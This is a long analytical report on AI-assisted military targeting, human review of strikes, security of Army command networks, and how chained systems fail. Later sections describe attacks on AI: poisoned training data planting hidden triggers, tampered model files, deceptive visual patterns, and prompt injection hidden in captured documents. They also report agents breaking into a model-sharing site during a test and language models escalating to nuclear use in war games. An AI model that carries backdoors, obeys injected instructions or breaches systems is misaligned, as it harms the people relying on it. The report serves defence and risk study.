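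Reliable software can make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if reviewers catch a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and alert reviewers catch 60 of those errors, leaving 40. If a better system gets only 20 wrong and complacent reviewers catch five, 15 errors remain.

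### Improving the review

How well a human check works depends on how often the reviewer looks closely. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors when looking closely, but looks closely at only 30 per cent of cases, catches 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 per cent of all errors. If 1,000 targets include 50 mistakes, 36 or 37 get through. Training that raises the reviewer's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent would catch less than one more mistake. Looking closely at 60 per cent of cases instead would catch 13 or 14 more.

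Selecting which targets to review also helps. If the software marks the 30 per cent of targets with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 80 per cent of the mistakes, the same reviewer catches 72 per cent of all mistakes without any extra time. This depends on reliable confidence scores, and it would miss a school listed in the database as a naval building with a high confidence score.

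Evidence from medicine suggests that showing people the reasons for an AI's recommendation does little to help them catch its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and X-rays. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had used, their accuracy was still 9 points below what they achieved alone. Highlighting part of a picture may persuade people without helping them find the error. A targeting screen should give reviewers something to check the recommendation against, such as the original video, the date of the last inspection, and reports that disagree. Kahn and colleagues likewise cite research in which the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently.

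Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 alongside other designs that make people think first. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy staff would probably press to have them removed. In the West Point experiment every cadet judged first, so it can't show whether that order helped. An army short of time could require reviewers to judge first for a random sample of targets and for every target near homes, schools or hospitals.

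Commanders could learn how carefully reviewers check targets by planting test cases. Airports already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The practice also counters people's tendency to miss rare objects. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If a headquarters added 20 false targets a day, reviewers who caught 90 per cent would stop about 18, while those who caught 27 per cent would stop five or six. Commanders would know within a day that the check had weakened. The software would have to make it impossible to fire at a planted target, and reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise one.

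Limiting the pace of approvals protects the time for each review. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each spending at least ten minutes per review, can complete at most 1,440 reviews a day. If every target needs two reviews, the limit is 720 targets. A commander who wants 1,000 must provide more reviewers or openly lower the standard. A minimum review time removes the incentive to rush, although it doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention.

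Two reviewers catch many more errors than one if they work independently. If each catches 27 per cent, together they would catch 47 per cent (1 − 0.73²). They would catch far fewer if the second saw the first's approval and relied on it, or if both used the same outdated record. The second reviewer should therefore start without knowing the first's decision and look for evidence against the strike, preferably from another source.

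I expect planted cases to be the best of these measures to start with, because they show whether the others work. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Checking the results of real strikes would reveal mistakes that nobody had thought to plant. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

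### When a check costs lives

People also make mistakes without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so sending more decisions to a person doesn't always make those decisions more accurate. It can be as dangerous for a reviewer to reject a correct warning as to accept a false one.

Delays can also get people killed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, cites this as a safety gain for American crews. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning about a missile battery that took that long could easily have arrived after the aircraft had passed it.

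But this example involves a warning, and a false warning usually leads only to a detour. It supports sending warnings automatically but gives little guidance on how long to spend approving a strike. For strikes, the risk of waiting depends mainly on the target. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, while a factory will still be there tomorrow. The White House count for Iran included 1,450 industrial targets. An army could reasonably allow a few minutes for the launcher and require a full review, with fresh imagery, for the factory.

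The case for setting limits beforehand is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, since there may be no time for anything else. Even then, the limits can be narrow. A battery could fire automatically only at objects flying faster and higher than any aircraft, and leave everything else to a person.

Commanders also fear losing to a less careful enemy. General Dagvin Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, told CBS News in *AI warfare is here* (2026) that it would be foolish not to adopt AI, because adversaries will. That is a fair reason to use the software but a weaker reason to shorten every review. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. After more than 13,000 strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

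### Generals who see everything

A shared picture could also move the decision from the officer on the spot to a senior commander. In 2009, P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution described a four-star general who watched live drone video of a compound for two hours, then ordered the attack himself and chose the size of the bomb.

That target received more attention from an experienced officer than most targets ever will. But for those two hours the general wasn't doing the work that only he could do. Subordinates who get used to waiting for a general's decision will also struggle when jamming cuts the link.

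There is limited evidence that combat clouds centralise decisions. At African Lion, a 2026 exercise in Morocco, staff in an operations centre hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield used Maven to support a decision that took three minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target, but the report doesn't say whether an officer closer to the guns would once have made that decision. The looser rules for strikes in Somalia moved approval down the ranks, so rules can decentralise decisions even as the technology makes central control easier.

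The number of targets also limits how many decisions a general can take over. At 330 targets a day, a commander who spent five minutes on each would need more than 27 hours. Senior officers are therefore more likely to step in on a few prominent or politically sensitive strikes and leave the rest to their staff. They could avoid much of the confusion by deciding before the battle which kinds of target need their approval, and by letting the officer on the spot decide the others even when headquarters is watching.

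## Attacks on the network, the software and the models

An intruder who gains access to the connection a general uses to watch a distant compound could watch it too. The same data pool holds supply records, the target list and the positions of friendly units, so its access rules determine what an intruder can reach with one stolen password.

Those rules matter because a large force will lose some of its passwords and devices. Suppose each of a division's 10,000 soldiers has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a working tablet or login to the enemy on any given day. The chance that at least one soldier does so is about 63 per cent a day (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) and 99.9 per cent over a week. Training can lower these odds, but designers still have to plan for an enemy who already has access to the network.

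### Secrecy, accuracy and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by whether they damage secrecy, accuracy or availability. Copying the target list damages secrecy but leaves the map looking the same. Moving a friendly unit's symbol by two kilometres damages accuracy, and officers may fire on their own side. Shutting down the service, like jamming, damages availability, but users notice at once and can switch to voice radio and paper. A loss of accuracy is often the most dangerous because people go on trusting the map.

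A breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, shows how many systems a single intrusion could affect. The platform runs scores of applications, according to Global News' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, a Reuters report of November 2026. One of them combines air-defence radar feeds from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. An unnamed source told Reuters that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the whole platform.

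Nobody has shown that the hackers opened any of those applications, as IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* points out. Another unnamed source, quoted in Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, called the breach a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical system. The best-documented damage was to availability. After the discovery, staff could no longer update applications on the platform, so they could not fix newly disclosed flaws.

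### The memo on the Army's prototype

A year earlier, in a memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli wrote that the US Army should treat the first prototype of its NGC2 network as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected. Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, was responsible for authorising the prototype. Pomerleau first reported the story in Breaking Defense, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, on 1 October according to ExecutiveGov.

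Reuters also saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* gives its main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or job.
- The system kept no record of what users did.
- It ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws that someone still had to examine.

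The first two findings were worse than the flaw counts, because one stolen login would have given a thief access to everything, and investigators would have had no record of what the thief read or changed. The flaw counts sound the most alarming but are the hardest to interpret, since code scanners also flag weaknesses that no attacker could reach. Pomerleau reports that Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

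Anduril did rush the work, and had a prototype running in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. In an article of 30 September, the company described an exercise in which soldiers using the system fired 26 live howitzer missions, much faster than crews with the old equipment. An exercise like that measures speed and would not reveal any of the faults Chiulli listed.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing risks. According to The Sunday Guardian, he also said that the developers had fixed many problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

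These replies are partly persuasive. Assessors are supposed to find faults in a prototype, and nearly four weeks passed between the memo and the first news report. But Palantir was defending its own product, whereas Chiulli's worries about access and records concerned the whole system. The people who said the faults were fixed were either responsible for the system or paid to build it, and they offered no new assessment that outsiders could compare with the memo.

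### Fort Irwin, ten months later

DefenseScoop reports that about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in July 2026. By then the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Officials said every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. They had also turned away suppliers that couldn't meet the security requirements.

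During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators looked for signs of a break-in. This is a clear improvement on a system that kept no record of its users' activity. The Army didn't tell Axios whether the application had been compromised, so the software may have caught a real break-in or raised a false alarm. False alarms are also a problem, because soldiers lose the application until somebody clears it.

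Much less is public about Chiulli's first finding. The officials described how they check software but gave no figures for how much data an ordinary user can now open. A simple test would be to give friendly hackers one soldier's login and count the records they can open.

The Army announced on 29 July that NGC2 was ready to expand to more units. Major General Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized" (DVIDS, *Army leaders*). In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the system, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). It also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

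Each supplier also uses code written by others. A mapping application may contain dozens of free software libraries, and an attacker who alters one can reach every application that includes it. One defence is a software bill of materials, which lists these components. When researchers discover a flaw in a library, the Army can search the lists to find every affected application. The Air Force planned to block software without a verified list, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office*.

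Neither a list of a program's components nor a digital signature shows that the software is safe. A signature proves who released an update and that nobody has changed it since. In 2020, intruders broke into the American company SolarWinds and hid their own code in an update before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including US government agencies. Suppliers therefore have to protect the computers they build software on, and customers still need monitoring that can detect when a trusted program does something new.

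### One request under zero trust

Zero trust is meant to limit the damage from a stolen login. Suppose a fire support officer wants to see the drone image behind a reported tank. The system handles the request roughly as follows:

1. *Identity.* The officer logs in with a card and a PIN. An identity service confirms them and issues a digital token, which expires after a set time.
2. *Device.* The tablet presents a certificate to prove that the Army issued it, and reports whether its software is up to date.
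3. *Attributes.* The software looks up the officer's clearance, nationality and current job, and reads the secrecy label on the image.
4. *Decision.* A policy server compares these facts with the rules. If they match, an enforcement point opens a connection to that image and nothing else.
5. *Logging.* The system records who asked for what, from which device, and the result. Monitoring software then looks for unusual patterns, such as an artillery officer opening 4,000 personnel files overnight.

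The early NGC2 prototype could recognise an authorised user, but according to Chiulli it lacked the limits in steps 3 and 4 and the record in step 5.

Designers also divide the network into small zones, a practice called microsegmentation, so that an intruder has to pass another check to move between them. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, wants to let a corps commander take more risks with data inside the corps. That data would have to pass through a security device before entering SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. Stanton says in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) that he will not let a commander's "dirty data" into the wider network. This division is sensible because it lets a commander accept a risk for the sake of speed without imposing it on everyone else.

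Zero trust protects secrecy better than accuracy. An authorised officer can pass every check and then enter a false position, by mistake or on purpose. The log would help investigators find out who entered it, but the map would be wrong in the meantime.

The checks also have to suit people in combat. Ellis told reporters that an early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Soldiers in that position will leave tablets unlocked or share a login. Commanders had the suppliers redesign the software so that a soldier logs in once and other checks continue in the background.

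### When the identity service is out of reach

Jamming can cut a tablet off from the identity service, as it can from a server that holds decryption keys. The tablet then can't get a new token, and the officer may lose the image when the gun crews need it.

One remedy is to let tokens last longer. If each token lasts 24 hours and tablets renew them every 12, every user has between 12 and 24 hours of access left when the link fails. An enemy who captures an unlocked tablet has the same access, because the message cancelling its token can't get through. One-hour tokens would limit the enemy to an hour, but would also lock out the whole unit soon after the jamming starts.

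A better arrangement is to put a small identity server on the unit's own edge node, with the accounts and permissions of the people who serve there. The unit can then issue tokens and cancel a lost tablet's access without help from the centre. The server will have no account for an ally or a replacement who arrives after the link has failed, so a local commander needs the authority to grant them temporary access. The node also becomes more valuable to capture, and its copy of the list of cancelled accounts goes out of date.

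Someone must also decide what a system should do when it cannot run a check. The Air Force plan in Defense-Aerospace requires anything that fails a check to shut down or isolate itself rather than fall back to an unprotected state. That is right for a personnel database, but people could die if a radio blocks a missile warning because its certificate expired during the battle. A unit could keep warnings and its own map available to anyone already logged in, while agents' reports stay locked. An emergency override might cover the cases in between, provided the device records each use and sends the record when the link returns.

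### The 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's 2022 zero-trust strategy lists 152 activities. Defense Department components must complete 91 of them, the target level, by 30 September 2027 and reach a more advanced level by fiscal 2032. By February 2025, after 27 months, they had completed 14 per cent of the target-level work, according to the department's *'Zero Trust' Architecture Could Prevent Adversary Data Theft, Protect Warfighters*. To finish the rest in the remaining 31 months, they would have to work more than five times as fast, although the early months of such a project often go into planning.

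The deadline still stood in November 2026, but the recent figures cover only parts of the department. GAO found that 12 of 18 major business programmes, which handle work such as pay and health records, had introduced zero trust to some degree. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs* reports that three of the other six planned to adopt it, whereas MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* reports that none of the six planned to do so by the deadline. Both would be correct if three programmes plan to adopt it after the deadline.

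The Pentagon also had only two approved teams to assess whether zero trust was in place. With about 300 days left in early December, two teams visiting all 58 components would have around ten days for each. The department is trying to add teams.

Identity is the main unfinished part. Ryan McArthur, a Pentagon technology official, said on 2 December that the department and the services still ran several separate identity systems (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*). This is a serious gap for CJADC2 because a Navy server can't apply a rule about an Army officer whose account it doesn't recognise. Progress with allies has been better in places. For example, the Pentagon recently linked its unclassified identity system with Canada's (MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*).

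The 2027 date doesn't cover weapons. The Pentagon aims only to begin introducing zero trust on weapons and similar equipment in 2030, according to UA.News' *Pentagon sets 2030 target for weapons cyber protection*. For years, a combat cloud will therefore connect office networks that use zero trust to weapons that don't yet have it.

Meeting the deadline wouldn't prove that the network is safe. Greg Bird of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said in November that agencies now had to show that their tools detect threats and limit an attacker's movement (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). Stanton added that a command can't operate such a system without trained people.

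### Poisoned data and altered model files

An attacker can also target the AI models by corrupting their training data. If someone slips mislabelled images into a training set, the model may learn to overlook a certain vehicle, or to overlook it only when it carries a particular mark. The model would behave normally in tests that don't include the mark. This risk grows if soldiers retrain models near the front, as the Army wants, because fewer people will check the new images.

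A large training set doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data that included a few harmful documents. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden response in every model, even though the largest, with 13 billion parameters, learned from far more clean text than the smallest. The planted response was only gibberish, and the experiment didn't cover image models, so it shows that poisoning is feasible but doesn't measure the danger to a model that detects tanks.

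In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend recording where training data came from and signing the data digitally. Signatures reliably expose later tampering but can't show that the data was correct when it was signed. There is weaker evidence that searching a finished model for hidden responses works, because testers usually don't know what to look for.

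Attackers can also tamper with the file of a finished model. Some common file formats allow hidden commands to run when a computer opens the model. Safer formats remove that danger by storing only numbers. A digital signature lets a drone reject a model that anyone has altered since its approval. These two defences are the best supported against attacks on AI, because they rely on ordinary cryptography and simple file rules. Scanning files for malicious code is less reliable. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two harmful models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, that the site's scanner had not flagged.

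OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Stanton told Harper that this was "eye-opening" but that the defences are the same whether or not someone ordered the AI system to attack. An army that downloads a public model should keep its own approved copy, so that a later breach of the site can't change what its vehicles run.

### Inputs made to deceive

An enemy can fool a model without altering it by changing the appearance of objects in view of its sensors. Researchers have designed patterns that make a detector miss or mislabel an object, though to a person they look like little more than odd paint. These patterns work best when their designer can test them against the same model. An enemy could get that model from a captured drone, so encrypting the model file on board helps defend against these attacks as well as protecting the supplier's trade secrets.

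The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add deceptive images to the training set with the correct labels. *PBCAT* (Xiao Li and colleagues, 2025) improved detection by almost 30 per cent over earlier defences against one kind of deceptive texture. But that gain was measured in a laboratory, and an enemy will look for a pattern that the engineers didn't include. The US standards institute NIST warned in its 2025 guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary images. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER in 2025 to attack battlefield AI under realistic conditions, because the Pentagon had no established way of doing so.

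Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. A model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a document. For example, a captured file might contain an instruction to leave a certain brigade out of any summary.

Filters and extra training offer weak protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a deceived model can do.

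There is better evidence for such limits. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, which can't operate any tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software enforces the rules between them. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent without protection, and a hidden instruction could not make it take a forbidden action. An army should accept that drop in completed tasks for any agent that can move a drone or send an order. But the design doesn't stop a hidden instruction from distorting a summary, which is one more reason to read the original documents.

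### Decoys and false signals

Cheap decoys can deceive a military network, and using them takes no knowledge of computers. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The count comes from the side that benefited from it, but the method is clear. The cameras worked and the links accurately transmitted images of a wooden launcher, so zero-trust checks would not have caught the deception.

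False signals work in a similar way. Ships report their positions over a public radio system called AIS, which cannot reliably check the sender. In June 2021 ship-tracking websites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams, which didn't depend on AIS, exposed the tracks as false by showing both ships in port at Odesa, some 300 kilometres away.

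The main defence is therefore to compare readings from different kinds of sensor. Suppose an enemy has ten launchers and sets out 40 decoys, and an image model flags nine of the launchers and 20 of the decoys. Only 31 per cent of the flags are right. If a heat sensor then rules out 16 of the 20 decoys and, by mistake, one launcher whose engine is cold, eight of the remaining 12 flags are right. At one missile per flag, the attacker fires 16 fewer missiles at decoys but misses a second launcher. An enemy who puts a heater in each decoy can undo much of this gain.

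Watching a suspected launcher for longer also helps, since a real one has a crew and needs ammunition. But this ties up a drone, and the launcher may leave. The public evidence for these methods is mostly individual cases like the two above, which give no success rate. Decoys can cause harm even if they draw no missiles, because a reviewer has to spend time on each one the software flags.

### Fast updates and slow approval

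New decoys and newly discovered flaws require quick software updates, but security officials want time to inspect each update. Ellis argued at Fort Irwin that taking NGC2 apart for a full inspection after building it "would take forever". Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, said the biggest risk to national defence was moving too slowly. Patrick Arvidson, a former technical director at the National Security Agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that government security staff want a 100 per cent solution instead of an 80 per cent one, and called this preference "crippling".

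The strongest security argument for approving software updates quickly is that once a flaw in the old version becomes public, attackers can start using it. AI now also helps them find more flaws. If attackers need five days to exploit a flaw and approval of the fix takes 30 days, the system is exposed for 25 days.

Officials who want slower approval can cite the NGC2 memo, which described a system built so quickly that nobody could monitor it. A hurried update can also cause the kind of damage an attacker would. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Stanton wants to automate changes to military networks because people can't keep up with AI-driven attacks, but he warned that one change can have serious effects elsewhere in a system this complex.

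In 2022 the Pentagon set out a compromise called continuous authorisation. Officials approve how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without asking each time. This suits small fixes, especially if they go to a few users first. If only 50 of 1,000 tablets receive an update on the first day, a fault in it can disable only those 50, and the unit can return them to the previous version.

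It works less well for larger changes. An update that gives an application access to new data, lets an agent send orders or replaces a target-recognition model can pass every code scan and still be a bad idea. Someone who understands how soldiers will use these updates should review them first, even during a war, and the unit can keep running the old version until then.

Some equipment can't meet either timetable. According to UA.News, Patrick Thompson of the US Coast Guard said that certifying a ship's gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require cutting open the hull. Such weapons have to be protected by the network around them, for example by a device that blocks everything except a short list of valid commands.

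## How failures combine and what testing can show

A gun, a radio and an image model can each pass their own tests and still fail once connected. Suppose a strike depends on six steps: a sensor detects the target, a link carries the report, a gateway translates it, fusion software assigns it to the right track, a reviewer judges it correctly, and the order reaches the guns. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all six work about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). For the whole chain to work 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1 per cent of the time.

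Backups are meant to help, but they help much less when they share a cause of failure. The radio and satellite links in the earlier example, each down 20 per cent of the time, are both down 4 per cent of the time if they fail independently. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each link's failures come from something that stops both, such as a shared generator. That happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of the time. The other failures, 14 per cent for each link, coincide about 2 per cent of the time (0.14²). Both links are therefore down about 8 per cent of the time, twice as often as before. If each link fails with probability *q*, and a fraction β of its failures has the shared cause, the probability that both fail is:

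β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Engineers who assess nuclear plants call this the beta-factor model. If the same cause would also stop a third link, adding one lowers the chance that all the links fail together only to 6.3 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below 6 per cent. Halving β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, to 15 per cent lowers it to 5.9 per cent with only two links. Shared causes also matter more as equipment improves. If two links each fail 1 per cent of the time, they fail together once in 10,000 times when their failures are independent, but about 30 times as often when β is 30 per cent.

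### Where shared causes come from

This report has already described several shared causes of failure: services shared by Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, a database entry that every review of the school at Minab may have relied on, an image model running on two drones, and a faulty update sent to every tablet.

The US Army's decision to put both its test divisions on one data layer means that an error in that layer can affect both. Anduril, which leads that layer, said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system, according to MeriTalk's *Army Awards Anduril Up to $1.8B to Scale NGC2 Across I Corps* (2026). Having many suppliers protects the Army against one company's bad application, but not against a wrong position in the data layer, which every supplier's application will display.

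Weather can also be a shared cause of failure. In the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some of the Army's Starlink terminals overheated and carried less data when temperatures exceeded 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38°C). Soldiers cooled them with wet T-shirts, as Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) describes. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who manages the programme, prefers to look for such fixes before the Army spends "quadruple the cost" on tougher equipment. That is reasonable where soldiers have spare water and someone free to fetch it. But heat affects every terminal of the same type at once, so a different kind of radio would be a better backup than a second Starlink terminal.

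### Tight coupling

A system can fail even when every part of it meets its own specification. For example, engineers may set a detector's threshold low, so that it misses few targets, because they expect an officer to reject the false alarms. A gateway then drops the confidence score because the next format has no field for it. The officer sees only a label, assumes the software was sure, and approves the target.

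The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents of this kind after the 1979 failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he singled out systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little chance to pause or make substitutions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom stops another. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

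A combat cloud is complex because it connects many systems, and it becomes more tightly coupled as armies cut the time between detection and strike. Staff used to spend minutes retyping a report. That time was mostly wasted, but it also gave somebody a chance to telephone the observer to check it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. The researchers credited the good safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, and a rule that even the most junior sailor can halt a landing. An army could copy these practices, and they are worth adopting, but the carrier's record is weak evidence that they would work as well in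 a combat cloud. A deck crew repeats the same operation thousands of times and sees at once when something goes wrong, whereas the staff of a combat cloud use software that keeps changing and may never learn that a strike hit the wrong people.

### False warnings at NORAD

Both schools can cite false alarms at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, as evidence. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had let data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert within minutes.

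NORAD then built a separate facility for tests, but this could not prevent the fault of 3 June 1980, when a 46-cent computer chip failed and began inserting false numbers of missiles into messages to other headquarters. Bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different headquarters disagreed, the sensors again showed no missiles, and officers called off the alert. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

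The checks worked because the sensor sites didn't depend on the computer that had failed, and because a missile from the Soviet Union takes up to half an hour to arrive. A combat cloud can lose both advantages. If an officer looks up the original radar reading through the same data layer that produced the wrong track, the reading may be wrong too. An old-fashioned direct line to the radar crew is cheap and worth keeping.

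Simulated data could also still be mistaken for real data, as happened in 1979. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that software at the Army's Mojave exercise linked real soldiers and computer-generated units in one environment. Every simulated track in such an exercise needs a label that no gateway can drop.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. The NORAD cases fit that finding, because although people caught each error, a new fault appeared after the organisation had fixed the last one.

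### Two fast systems facing each other

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a round, and the book's price peaked at over $23 million. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would pass $20 million after 55 rounds.

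Opposing armies could create a similar loop. One side's software might treat a rise in radar activity as a sign of attack and recommend moving missile launchers out of their bases. The other side's software might then treat that movement as a sign of attack and recommend turning on more radars. With software, each round could take minutes. When officers wrote such assessments by hand, a round might have taken a day, which left time for someone to doubt the pattern or call the other capital.

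Neither side can test for this properly because neither has the other's software. Each can test its own system against several invented opponents, including a copy of itself, and look for loops. A person should also have to approve any step, even one that involves no firing, that the enemy could see and mistake for preparation to attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation by having language models play leaders in war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early example in 2024, using five models that are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises what appears to be this study. Eight copies of a model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model was prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear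 weapons. The study had no human players in the same game, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a crisis game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, responded to a crisis near Taiwan in which an American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models behaved less like the experts.

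The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways. They were more in favour of holding fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also readier to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing added the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A staff would therefore learn very little from such a model about how a particular enemy general would behave.

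Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. A random accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

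At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the accident rule raised to the maximum. The total therefore overstates how often the models chose all-out war, but it also shows how easily a "limited" nuclear step can lead to it.

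GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely went beyond nuclear threats. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that goes up to 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

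These games are weak evidence about real command. The models played heads of state in a contest with a winner, and some of their instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again. A headquarters mostly uses language models to summarise reports and draft plans, which officers then debate. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The comparison with human experts is also limited, because the experts knew that nobody would die.

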